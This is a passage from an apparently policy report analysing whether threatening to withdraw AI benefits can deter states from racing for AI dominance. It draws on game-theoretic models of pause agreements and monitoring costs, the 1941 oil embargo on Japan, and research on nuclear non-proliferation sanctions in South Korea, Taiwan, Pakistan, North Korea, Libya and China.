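Suppose the benefits are worth 2 percent of a country's output each year, and the provider needs six months to discover a breakout and cut off the benefits. If the race lasts another twenty years, the country loses nineteen and a half years of benefits, worth 39 percent of one year's output. If the race lasts two years, it loses a year and a half of benefits, worth 3 percent. To make the two-year loss as large as the twenty-year loss, the provider would have to supply benefits worth 26 percent of output a year.

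This calculation gives a benefit twenty years from now the same weight as one today. If the leaders discount the future at 5 percent a year, the longer loss falls to about 24 percent of a year's output, while the shorter one hardly changes. A slower response mainly reduces the shorter loss. If the provider took eighteen months to respond, the longer loss, without discounting, would fall by a twentieth to 37 percent, and the shorter one would fall by two-thirds to 1 percent.

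In the earlier worked example, benefits worth 10 raised the minimum chance of winning at which a state would race from about 11.4 percent to 15 percent. If the benefits were worth 10 over twenty years, they would be worth less than 0.8 over two years, and that minimum would rise only to about 11.6 percent.

A provider that won the race could still punish a cheater by excluding it from the new wealth, which might cost the cheater far more than 3 percent of a year's output. But the cheater would suffer this only if it lost. The threat would also deter a state only if that state believed the winner would share the wealth with it for complying. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage could break a promise to share without fearing retaliation.

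A short race may still make some states easier to restrain, because a state that is behind has less time to catch up. Aarne and Petrie suggest that AI could speed up its own development so much that laggards could not catch up while the growth continued. In the worked example, if a shorter race cut a state's chance of winning from 20 percent to 10 percent, its net gain from racing would fall from 19 to −3, so it would not race even if it received no benefits.

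This helps only if the state can safely abstain. If a rival keeps racing, so that R is −15, the state still gains 12 by racing with a 10 percent chance of winning. A state level with the leader may also think its chances are as good in a two-year race as in a twenty-year one. Aarne and Petrie warn that a militarily strong state that expects to fall hopelessly behind may feel pressure to use its forces while they still give it an advantage.

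### How soon the race might end

Even the length of the final stretch of the race is very uncertain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, 2026) reports forecasts from the AI Futures Model for the time between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months, but the 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

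A government that cheats at the start of this period would lose the same 2 percent benefit after six months. If it thinks the period will last nine months, it would expect to lose only three months of benefits, worth 0.5 percent of a year's output. The expected loss rises to 2 percent for a period of 18 months and 30 percent for one of 15.5 years. Whether the threat deters a near rival depends on its leaders' own expectations, which none of these forecasts shows.

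A government may also wait until later in the period to cheat. If it cheated with less than six months left, the race would end before the provider responded, so the government would lose no benefits during the race.

### How the response window shrinks

The provider's response also has to come while it can still affect who wins. The response window is the time between discovering a breakout and the moment when no response can change the winner. Gan instead measures the window from the start of the breakout, so inspectors have to find the breakout within that time.

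In Gan's model, two countries agree to pause frontier AI development for 36 months. The follower is six months behind the leader. It advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up methods the leader has already developed. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of its progress at first but fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumes development while the leader stands still.

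If both countries' research speeds were constant, the catch-up time would be

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. When u is large, the follower has been relying heavily on the leader and slows down sharply as it draws level.

The gap between the countries stays the same during the pause, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the pace of progress, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. If the follower breaks out one year into the pause, it catches up in 8.61 months, compared with 5.74 months if it breaks out after two years.

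Gan then asks how long both countries would want to keep the agreement. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one breaks out and the other never responds, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If inspectors discover the breakout in time, the other country restarts its programme and both get 1.0. A country deciding whether to cheat therefore compares a guaranteed 2.5 with a gamble between 3.2 and 1.0. It complies if it thinks there is at least a 32 percent chance that inspectors will catch it in time.

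As the window shrinks, the countries must pay for more intensive monitoring to keep that chance at 32 percent. Neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 for each discovery per month that inspectors would make on average, so the shortest window that can support cooperation is

ln(2.2 / 1.5) / (1.5 / 27) ≈ 6.89 months

An unanswered breakout and a race differ by 2.2, while cooperation and a race differ by 1.5. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause.

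| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

In month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the monitoring would cost so much that both countries would rather race and accept a payoff of 1.0.

### What the model implies for benefits

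In Gan's model, the penalty for cheating is a resumed race, and no provider withdraws any benefits. Suppose the same game also gives the follower benefits worth 0.5, which it loses only if inspectors catch it in time, and that providing them doesn't lower the leader's payoff. The shortest workable window then falls to about 5.4 months, and the agreement lasts until roughly month 26.

But if providing the benefits reduces the leader's payoff by the full 0.5, the leader gains only 1.0 from cooperating. It is then more tempted to break out itself and less willing to pay for monitoring, so the agreement fails from the start. A provider would therefore do better to offer something it loses little by sharing, such as access to a model it has already built, than cash.

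Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The agreement would last until at least month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, and could not start if monitoring cost twice as much. Even a two-month delay in restarting the leader's programme would make the agreement end earlier, in month 10.9. Gan applies the argument to Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that includes a five-year pause.

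A visible lead can stay the same while the time to respond shrinks. The problem is worse for near rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is too quickly for an agreement at Gan's baseline monitoring cost.

A larger weakness is that the model treats being overtaken as defeat. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower breaks out at the start of the pause and overtakes the leader, which waits the full 36 months before restarting. The leader still reaches the most advanced stage first, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and its own research runs at only about 13 percent of the leader's pace. The shrinking window therefore matters only if the follower can use a temporary lead to gain something lasting.

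Gan also considers a much more dangerous race, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start. At first the leader would rather let the follower advance than restart the race, so its threat to race is not credible. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the danger enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. A leader that considered restarting too dangerous could still withdraw benefits, a weaker but much safer punishment.

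Better algorithms could shrink the window further. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls 3- to 60-fold each year. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years at the slower rate and about three at the faster. Inspectors would have little chance of finding a run on three chips, and a provider could not stop it by withholding new ones. Barnett thinks governments would also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months.

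A long race leaves a state with more benefits to lose, but it may also make a breakout faster and easier to hide. For the threat of withdrawing them to keep working, the provider would have to improve its monitoring as the technology advanced.

### If decisive action takes hours

The threat of losing AI benefits fails if a state can win before anyone responds. Aarne and Petrie consider this possibility for agreements that use special hardware in AI chips to verify what states run on them. If verification were almost immediate, a cheater would have to complete its decisive action perhaps within hours. Writing in April 2025, they did not find this particularly plausible.

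If it became plausible for a state to gain a decisive strategic advantage within days, the threat of losing AI benefits would not deter it. A benefit worth 2 percent of annual output amounts to only about 0.005 percent of annual output per day. Faster verification would not solve the problem, because governments would still need time to decide what to do.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips which refuse to run forbidden work might then make an agreement more stable than verification alone. This would be deterrence by denial. But a state that secretly found a way around the restrictions could race while its rivals were still bound by them.

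### Japan's deadline in 1941

A provider that carries out its threat may create a deadline. If a state loses a supply it cannot replace, its leaders may decide to act before its stocks run out. Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 is the best-known example.

In July 1941, Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. President Franklin Roosevelt responded by freezing Japanese assets in the United States, and Britain and the Dutch East Indies took similar steps. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. It could in principle apply for licences to buy more, but American officials did not release the money to pay for it, and shipments stopped.

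At the end of July, Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the naval general staff, told Emperor Hirohito that the remaining oil would last about two years, or eighteen months if Japan went to war. Each month of negotiation therefore used up fuel the navy would need if the talks failed. In early September, Japan's leaders agreed to prepare for war unless diplomacy succeeded by early October. They let that date pass, but in November they set a new deadline of the end of the month.

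The embargo did lead Japan to offer, in November, to withdraw its troops from southern Indochina if the United States supplied oil again. But Washington also wanted Japan to leave China, and Japan's leaders refused. On 1 December they decided to go to war. Within a week, Japanese forces had attacked Pearl Harbor and begun a campaign to seize South-East Asia, including the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

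As Jervis argues, Japan's leaders fought because they thought holding back would badly erode their position. The embargo made waiting worse. It lowered R, because Japan would weaken if it stayed at peace, and it lowered Japan's chance of winning a later war. In the earlier table with R = −15, a state gains 34 by racing if it has a 20 percent chance of winning, but only 12 if it has a 10 percent chance. If its leaders expect their chance to fall from 20 to 10 percent within a year, they have a strong reason to act now. The provider can't deter them by threatening to withdraw benefits it has already withdrawn.

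The political scientist Dale Copeland developed a general theory of this danger in his 1996 article *Economic Interdependence and War* and a 2015 book of the same title. He argues that whether trade restrains a dependent state depends on what its leaders expect. If they expect trade to continue, they have reason to avoid a war that would cut off a valuable supply, but if they expect to lose that supply, they may fight to secure what they need before they grow weaker. Providing AI benefits that a recipient badly needs could therefore be dangerous if the recipient doubts they will continue.

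Historians disagree about how much the embargo caused the war. Japan's leaders approved an advance to the south on 2 July, before the asset freeze, and accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Michael Barnhart, in *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987), traces the conflict to officers who concluded from the First World War that Japan needed to control its own resources. This suggests that the embargo affected when the war began more than whether it happened. Copeland's theory can also explain the search for self-sufficiency, because that search came from a fear of losing access to resources. But the United States restricted trade largely because of Japan's conquests, so Japan's leaders helped bring about the loss they feared.

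Historians also dispute whether Roosevelt intended to stop all the oil. Irvine Anderson, in *The 1941 De Facto Embargo on Oil to Japan* (1975), argues that officials turned a more flexible policy into a complete embargo. Waldo Heinrichs, in *Threshold of War* (1988), thinks Roosevelt wanted a firm embargo, partly to discourage Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. If Anderson is right, officials can carry out a threat more harshly than their leaders planned, and the target cannot easily tell whether the leaders intended it.

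An AI cut-off would differ from the oil embargo on Japan because chips keep working after deliveries stop, while oil runs out. A racing state would still feel some time pressure, because it needs more and more computing power to stay at the frontier. Japan could also hope to capture and use oilfields, but a state that invaded Taiwan might destroy the chip factories there, and would struggle to run any that survived without foreign machines and materials. It would probably find it easier to race with the chips it already had. Nuclear weapons would also make attacking a major power far more dangerous than it was in 1941.

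American chip restrictions since 2022 have not led China to war. But China could still make some chips, rent others abroad and use its own models, so it never faced a deadline like Japan's. A complete cut-off would be a harder test. The provider could reduce the danger by stating in advance exactly what the state must do to regain its supplies, and by asking for something its leaders could accept. The leaders would then still have something to gain by stopping, even after the provider had carried out its threat.

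## Regime security and the record of nuclear programmes

In practice a few rulers make a state's decisions, although this report has so far treated the state as a single decision-maker. Those rulers may not share their country's losses. An embargo can make a country much poorer without weakening its ruler, and he can lose his office or his life by making a concession, even one that makes the country richer. Regime security means the rulers' survival in power, as distinct from the country's safety.

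Suppose the AI benefits in the earlier worked example are worth 10 to the country but only 3 to its ruler, because most of them go to hospitals, companies and consumers whose support he does not need. With an 80 percent chance of punishment, his expected loss falls from 8 to 2.4. Without the benefits, he would race if his chance of winning were at least about 11.4 percent. The risk of losing them raises that minimum to only about 12.5 percent, compared with 15 percent if he valued them at 10.

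Suppose he also thinks that abstaining would raise his chance of being overthrown by 5 percentage points, and he counts being overthrown as a loss of 400. R, the value he places on abstaining, then falls by 20. At a 10 percent chance of winning, he previously expected racing to leave him 3 worse off than abstaining, and now he expects it to leave him 17 better off.

Nuclear programmes provide the best evidence of how rulers respond to threats to withdraw benefits. Since the 1970s, the United States has repeatedly threatened to cut off aid, trade, reactor fuel or military protection if a government tried to build a nuclear weapon.

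### Why rulers accept heavy national losses

*Nuclear Logics*, by the political scientist Etel Solingen, compares nine countries in East Asia and the Middle East. East Asian governments other than North Korea have generally renounced nuclear weapons since the late 1960s. In the Middle East, outsiders suspected Iran, Iraq, Israel and Libya of seeking them, with Egypt as the exception. Danger from abroad does not explain this difference well, since South Korea and Taiwan renounced nuclear weapons despite having very threatening neighbours.

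In *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers, Solingen explains why some states seek nuclear weapons and others don't by looking at how their rulers stay in power. Some rulers rely on economic growth through foreign trade and investment. A nuclear programme would put their markets, capital and reputation at risk, so they have good reason to avoid one. Others rely on self-sufficiency, state and military industries, and nationalism. They have less to lose abroad, and a bomb helps them win support at home. An earlier study by Solingen covered 98 ruling coalitions in 19 states between 1948 and 1993, and found that coalitions favouring integration into the world economy avoided weapons of mass destruction.

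However, a ruler's economic strategy is hard to separate from his alliances. South Korea and Japan grew rich by exporting to the United States, which also protected them. Solingen acknowledges that in Japan the alliance, public opposition to nuclear weapons and the governing party's economic strategy all favoured the same outcome, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one.

Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, focus on the ruler's power over his own government. In a personalist dictatorship, one man controls appointments, policy and the security forces, and neither a party nor an army can restrain him. He often keeps his army weak because strong generals could overthrow him. Saddam Hussein limited communication even between senior officers, which made basic military planning almost impossible. A nuclear programme offers such a ruler protection from foreign attack while entrusting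 the new military power to scientists, who are less likely than generals to stage a coup.

A dictator can also make other people bear the cost of a nuclear programme. Way and Weeks cite an estimate that North Korea spent $700 million a year on nuclear weapons, or nearly 2 percent of its economic output. Large numbers of North Koreans starved in the 1990s while the programme continued. Foreign condemnation may even help a dictator, because he can blame foreigners for the country's problems.

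Way and Weeks test the argument with data from 1946 to 2009. Using one set of programme dates, they find that personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7 percent of the years they held power, compared with 2.1 percent for other governments. Another set gives 5.4 and 2.7 percent. When they control for national wealth, military capabilities and the number of neighbouring states, and exclude countries with very small economies, the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons are about five or six times higher for personalist regimes.

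Some of this gap reflects incompetence. Libya pursued a bomb from 1970 to 2003 without getting one, and each of those years counts in the totals. Way and Weeks therefore also run separate models of when programmes began. In one, a personalist regime is about two and a half times as likely as other regimes to start a programme in a given year. This estimate is much less certain, because the data contain only 15 to 17 starts.

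Personalist rulers can be vulnerable to economic pressure. Way and Weeks cite research by Escribà-Folch and Wright (2010), which found that sanctions were more likely to destabilise personalist dictators than military or party rulers. One explanation is that personalist dictators often need foreign money to pay their supporters. Cutting off that money could frighten a ruler far more than making his whole country poorer. A provider of AI benefits would have similar leverage if the ruler's supporters profited from them, but much less if the benefits went mainly to the public.

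### Why studies of sanctions miss the successes

American sanctions look like a poor way to stop a nuclear programme. Nicholas Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) counts 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions on a country with a programme under way. Matthew Fuhrmann notes in a review that the sanctions succeeded in only three, or about 14 percent (in Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019, *Roundtable XI-9*).

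Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this figure leaves out most of the successes. From the late 1970s, American laws required sanctions against countries that took certain steps towards a bomb. This made the threat credible, and governments that depended heavily on the United States chose not to start programmes. Those that did start them had little to lose from sanctions, or wanted a bomb badly enough to accept the loss, so sanctions rarely changed their minds.

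The success rate of imposed sanctions can be very misleading. Suppose 25 governments want nuclear weapons. Twenty depend on the United States and give up the idea once the threat of sanctions becomes credible. The other five start programmes, and one stops because of sanctions. A study of imposed sanctions would find one success in five, although the policy stopped 21 of the 25 governments.

Miller tests this with a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In his book, he measures a state's dependence by its trade with the United States, the economic and military aid it receives and the American troops on its territory. He finds that dependent states have been less likely to pursue nuclear weapons since the policy began. According to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries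 began programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have since.

The countries seeking the bomb also changed. The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014) quotes Miller, who lists South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan, Israel and France as friends of the United States that pursued nuclear weapons before Washington strengthened its policy. The more recent cases were Iran, North Korea, Iraq and Libya, none of which depended much on the United States.

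Other changes could explain part of the decline. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and supplier countries began jointly restricting exports of nuclear technology in the mid-1970s. Miller replies in the symposium that the treaty was not enough on its own, because Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976. When he adds treaty membership to his statistical model, he finds that both membership and dependence on the United States reduce the odds of a programme.

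Another problem is that Miller mostly infers governments' reasons from their actions. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, points out that a government might hold back because of domestic politics rather than American threats. Miller agrees that he needed more internal government records, many of which remain secret.

His results suggest that a threat to withdraw AI benefits would work best on a state that already depends on them and has not yet begun the forbidden development. Near rivals already have large AI programmes, so they are more like the governments that had nuclear programmes when the United States imposed sanctions than the unknown number of governments it deterred from starting them.

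Miller argues that sanctions can still stop a running programme if its government did not expect them or underestimated the harm they would do. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before American law made punishment likely. Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down after broad international sanctions did more damage than they had expected. A near rival could similarly underestimate the harm of being cut off completely by many countries. But China has faced restrictions on advanced chips since 2022, so the threat of more would not surprise it much.

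### Why adversaries concede less

Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) finds that governments are most eager to sanction adversaries but win larger concessions from allies. Adversaries expect more disputes with each other. If one gives way today, it may enter the next dispute weaker and with a reputation for yielding, so it resists even when the sanctions hurt it more than the concession would. An ally worries less about future disputes and gives more weight to the immediate harm.

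Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) finds that threats that succeed before anyone imposes sanctions tend to win larger concessions. This is consistent with Miller's argument that much of the effect happens before sanctions begin.

A near rival that is also an adversary therefore risks further demands if it holds back. If Beijing agreed to limit its largest training runs, it might expect Washington to ask next for limits on chipmaking or military AI. This expectation lowers R in the condition for deterrence, and a provider cannot easily offset the reduction by offering more model access.

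### What happened in five countries

The five cases below differ in what the United States threatened to withdraw, how much the country needed it and what its rulers feared.

| Country | What the United States threatened or withdrew | Dependence on the United States | What its rulers feared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Reactor finance and military protection | Very high | North Korea, American withdrawal and economic decline | Cancelled a plutonium plant |
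| Taiwan, 1976–77 and 1988 | Nuclear cooperation and wider support | High | China, isolation and economic decline | Stopped, resumed secretly, stopped again |
| Pakistan, 1979–98 | Economic and military aid | Considerable, but the United States also needed Pakistan | India | Built and tested a bomb |
| North Korea, 1994–2006 | Fuel oil and two reactors | Low | Collapse and American attack | Froze one programme, then tested a bomb |
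| Libya, 2003 | Continued sanctions, with relief if it disarmed | Low, but it wanted foreign investment | Isolation, unrest and American attack | Gave up its programme |

The threat of losing benefits worked most clearly in South Korea. Park Chung-hee, its authoritarian president, began seeking a nuclear weapon after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971. He arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1975 American officials warned that the purchase would endanger both the financing for South Korea's next power reactor and its security relationship with the United States. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

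Park needed American troops to deter North Korea, and his rule depended on economic growth. Solingen argues that a bomb would have put growth, political stability and access to foreign markets and technology at risk. Park had wanted the bomb because he doubted American protection, so threatening to remove that protection could have strengthened his reasons for building one. The threat worked because the United States could still reassure him by keeping its troops in South Korea. Miller (2024) finds in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* that Washington generally used this mix of coercion and reassurance to manage its allies' interest in nuclear weapons.

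Taiwan also gave way, but not permanently. In 1976, after American officials became suspicious of its work on plutonium, Taiwan promised not to extract any. The following year it accepted further restrictions on its nuclear research. Solingen quotes the analyst Joseph Yager, who wondered why Taiwan's authorities had yielded so readily. She answers that the governing Kuomintang party relied on growth and stability, which required foreign investment, export markets and nuclear technology.

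Taiwanese scientists nevertheless resumed secret work in the 1980s. Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear official who had been informing the Central Intelligence Agency, left for the United States in January 1988. American officials then pressed Taiwan to shut down a research reactor that could produce plutonium for weapons, and Taiwan complied. The threat had not prevented a breakout, but it ended one after an informant exposed it. A provider of AI benefits might also need the luck of having an informant, particularly if a state could hide its work in ordinary data centres.

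Pakistan's rulers had a much stronger reason to build a bomb. In 1971 India defeated Pakistan in a war that turned its eastern half into Bangladesh, and in 1974 India tested a nuclear device. The United States cut off aid in April 1979 after discovering that Pakistan was building a uranium enrichment plant. That December, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the United States agreed to provide $3.2 billion over six years, although Pakistan had not ended its programme.

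The United States did limit what Pakistan did openly. *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) describes how American governments that had failed to stop a programme still tried to prevent nuclear tests. Pakistan did not test a bomb while the aid continued. In 1990, after Soviet forces had left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and most aid stopped again. By then Pakistan could probably assemble a bomb. It tested several in May 1998, a little over two weeks after India's tests, even though the United States had offered aid if it refrained.

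Miller uses Pakistan as evidence that rewards work less well than sanctions. In the symposium, Andrew Coe argues that the rewards failed because Pakistan expected to receive them whether or not it stopped. If so, the case is weak evidence of what a conditional offer would achieve. The same problem could arise with AI, because cloud computing and model access would begin as rewards, and a provider that needed the recipient for another purpose might keep supplying them after a breakout. Bell and Tretter (2023) also expect nuclear bargains to become more expensive and the United States to become less able to make and uphold them.

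In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors. According to CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, the freeze lasted eight years. The benefits probably helped it last, but North Korea worked secretly on uranium enrichment. After American officials confronted North Korea about this in 2002, the United States and its partners stopped the oil. North Korea expelled inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted its plutonium reactor within a few months. In October 2006 it tested a bomb.

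The oil did little to keep the regime in power, and China supplied far more of the country's food and fuel. Losing the oil made North Korea slightly poorer, while a bomb might protect it from invasion. Way and Weeks think that Saddam Hussein's fall in 2003 made Kim Jong Il want one more. Chinese and Soviet protection had not stopped North Korea from wanting a bomb either. Solingen notes that the country became interested in nuclear weapons long before the Soviet Union collapsed.

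Libya looks like a counterexample to Way and Weeks, because Muammar Gaddafi, a personalist ruler, gave up his nuclear programme. Libya had been under American sanctions, and for several years United Nations sanctions as well, largely because it supported terrorism. Gaddafi wanted foreign investment in his oil industry and faced discontent and armed Islamist opposition at home. Secret talks with Britain and the United States about his weapons began around the time of the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. That October, officials intercepted a ship carrying uranium enrichment parts to Libya, and in December Gaddafi announced that he would give up the programme.

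Historians disagree about whether the hope of trade or the fear of attack mattered more in Libya's decision to give up its nuclear programme. Libya was also giving up fairly little, because after decades of work it was still far from a bomb. Gaddafi could reasonably think that better relations would do more to keep him in power than centrifuge parts would.

In 2011 Libyans rose against Muammar Gaddafi. NATO aircraft attacked his forces, and rebels killed him that October. Nobody knows whether a bomb would have saved him or whether he could have built one by then. But a North Korean official had already described Libya's disarmament as a trick to make the country easier to attack. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* notes that two dictators ended their nuclear programmes and later lost their regimes and their lives, which gives other dictators a personal reason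 to keep their own programmes.

CNAS points out that Iraq, the other obvious example, dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but remained under sanctions until the United States invaded. A ruler who knows these cases may conclude that compliance would leave him weaker without making him safe. Before accepting an AI agreement, he would want to know what happens after he has closed his best laboratory, because the provider could still stop the benefits and he would have nothing left to bargain with.

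### Losing civilian benefits and losing protection

South Korea stood to lose American protection as well as money. Taiwan had no American troops or defence treaty by 1988, but it still depended on the United States for weapons and perhaps for help in a war. Most AI benefits, by contrast, are civilian, so losing a cloud contract would slow hospitals and companies but would not leave the country undefended.

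Miller's measure of dependence combines trade and aid with American troops, so its overall effect does not isolate the effect of losing civilian benefits. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) gives some reason to think that this loss can matter. A country with nuclear power plants has more of the technical skill needed for a weapons programme. But a secret weapons programme is more likely to attract attention in such a country, and sanctions can cut off foreign fuel and equipment that the plants need.

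Nuclear plants produced around half of Taiwan's electricity in the mid-1980s, so losing American cooperation could have disrupted its whole economy. A country that ran its banks, factories and electricity grid on foreign AI might be just as vulnerable. It would be less vulnerable than Taiwan was if it could switch to another model within weeks, because a power station takes longer to replace.

Of the five cases, North Korea comes closest to a test of threatening to withhold only civilian benefits, and there the threat failed. On some accounts, Libya responded mainly to economic incentives, but its rulers also feared attack. No case shows the loss of civilian benefits alone stopping rulers who thought a nuclear weapon was essential to their survival. The sample is very small, and North Korea received far less than an AI provider might eventually offer.

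South Korea and Taiwan also gave up nuclear weapons programmes, which were much less useful to their economies than advanced AI would be. A bomb threatened the trade on which their rulers depended and produced no growth, while AI could produce a great deal of it. The outward-looking rulers Solingen describes, who renounce nuclear weapons to protect economic growth, might want advanced AI for the same reason. A provider would have to convince them that foreign AI would deliver most of that growth without a frontier programme at home.

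### How AI could keep rulers in power

Nuclear weapons mainly protect rulers from foreign enemies, whereas AI can also help them against their own people. Police can use it to recognise faces, read messages and look for signs of unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that larger purchases were followed by less unrest.

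Dictators need soldiers to carry out orders and officials to watch everyone else, and any of them might refuse. More capable AI could remove this limit by doing more of the work, so that a ruler depends on fewer people. This would attract a ruler who distrusts his generals, as a nuclear programme does, but much more strongly, because he could also use AI at home.

AI could also threaten the ruler. Citizens might use a foreign model to get information that his censors block. A domestic company could become powerful enough to challenge the government, or a security chief could use the company's systems in a coup. Automation could destroy many jobs and provoke the unrest that the police had bought AI to prevent.

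A state that relies on foreign AI also risks the provider exploiting that dependence. A ministry that sends documents to an American model may reveal to the provider what it is working on. If the police rely on that model, the provider could switch it off during an uprising. The threat of withdrawal is meant to make a ruler comply, but it also gives a ruler who fears such exploitation a reason to refuse the benefits.

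A ruler might therefore place a negative value on some foreign AI. Suppose access would be worth 10 to his country's economy, but he counts the danger to his rule as a loss of 12. For him, B is −2, so he would be better off without access and a threat to end it would not deter him.

### Whether the Chinese Communist Party would prefer weaker AI

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman applies this argument to China. Supporters of the AI Futures Project's Plan A expect the Chinese Communist Party to become more willing to cooperate once it appreciates the danger of superintelligence. Friedman replies that Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer less capable AI under their own control to a stronger international project that exposed sensitive research, constrained the armed forces and weakened the Party.

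Friedman says only that they "might" prefer this, and he quotes no Chinese official or Party document. But his reasons are plausible. He argues that the Party considers technological self-reliance essential to regime security as well as to economic and military strength, and sees AI as a way to manage society. Xi Jinping, China's leader, told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should build AI hardware and software that it could control independently.

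The Party has sometimes accepted an economic cost to keep control. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted a share sale by the financial company Ant Group that would have raised more than $30 billion, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public. The regulators also had genuine concerns about financial risk, so politics may not have been the only reason. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy American chips is more direct evidence, although it also wanted to help Chinese chipmakers.

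Chinese rules from 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that encourages people to overthrow the state. An American company could adapt its model to these rules, but the Party would have to trust that company to keep censoring the model, and a Chinese developer is much easier to punish.

China's wider record suggests that the Party sometimes accepts foreign technology over weaker domestic alternatives. Millions of people in China use iPhones, and the country's factories have long bought foreign machines. In 2018 Apple transferred its Chinese customers' iCloud data to a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. The Party gained more control over the data, while Chinese customers kept a popular foreign product. The Party might accept foreign AI on similar terms in hospitals and factories, while insisting on Chinese systems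 for the police and armed forces.

How much AI capability the Party would give up to keep control probably depends on how far Chinese models trail American ones. When they trail by about half a year, keeping control does the economy little harm. A gap of several years could slow growth and leave the armed forces far behind. Foreign AI would then be much more valuable, but the Party would also have more reason to fear the country that supplied it. A wider gap could therefore make the Party both more interested in an agreement and more determined to keep developing its own models.

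China's political system matters too. Jessica Weeks, who wrote *Making it Personal* with Way, told On Wisconsin that party "machines", where other senior figures can remove the leader, are less likely to pursue nuclear weapons than regimes that one person dominates. She and Way class Mao Zedong's rule as personalist but not Jiang Zemin's. After Mao, China had the kind of collective leadership that CNAS (2021) describes in communist regimes, but has since moved back towards one-man rule. Xi abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and began a third term as Party leader in 2022.

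If Xi faces fewer constraints than Jiang did, losing AI benefits would deter him only if the loss mattered to him personally or to the few people who could still remove him. But the economy he inherited, unlike Mao's, depends on foreign trade. Solingen's theory therefore gives more reason to expect restraint than Way and Weeks's does, but research on nuclear programmes cannot settle which theory applies better to AI, which could bring both growth and control.

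The Party would probably be most willing to accept foreign AI that it could run itself, such as an open-weight model on chips inside China. It could inspect and censor the model, and no foreign company could switch it off during a crisis. But then the provider also could not withdraw it if China broke the agreement. Hosted access would preserve the provider's leverage, but it would also create the dependence the Party has most reason to avoid.

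## Whether the provider would cut off, and whether it would keep paying

The threat is weaker if a recipient expects to keep its AI benefits even if it cheats, or to lose them even if it complies. In the condition for deterrence, *q* covers only the first belief. A second variable, *a*, is needed for the chance that the provider will keep supplying a recipient that complies.

A state that complies then expects benefits worth aB. A state that races keeps the benefits only if it escapes punishment and the provider does not stop supplying them for some other reason, so it expects a(1 − q)B. The difference is what it expects to lose by racing:

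aB − a(1 − q)B = aqB

In the earlier example, B was 10 and q was 0.8. If the recipient trusts the provider completely, it expects to lose 8 by racing. If it sees an even chance that the provider will cut it off anyway, it expects to lose only 4.

### Why a provider might not cut off a cheat

If the recipient sees a 90 percent chance that the provider would discover a breakout but only a 50 percent chance that it would then cut off the benefits, q is 0.45. The band in which the threat changes the leaders' decision then narrows from 3.6 percentage points to about 2.

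Cutting off a large customer is expensive. President Jimmy Carter stopped the sale of about 17 million tonnes of American grain to the Soviet Union in January 1980, after it invaded Afghanistan. Argentina and other exporters replaced much of the grain, while American farmers complained about losing the business. Ronald Reagan promised during his campaign to end the embargo, and did so in April 1981, when Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

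Allies may also refuse to join a cut-off. In 1982 Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying American-designed equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The British, French, West German and Italian governments backed their companies, and he dropped the measure that November. A cut-off of AI chips would need cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and each would lose sales in a dispute that might matter more to Washington than to them.

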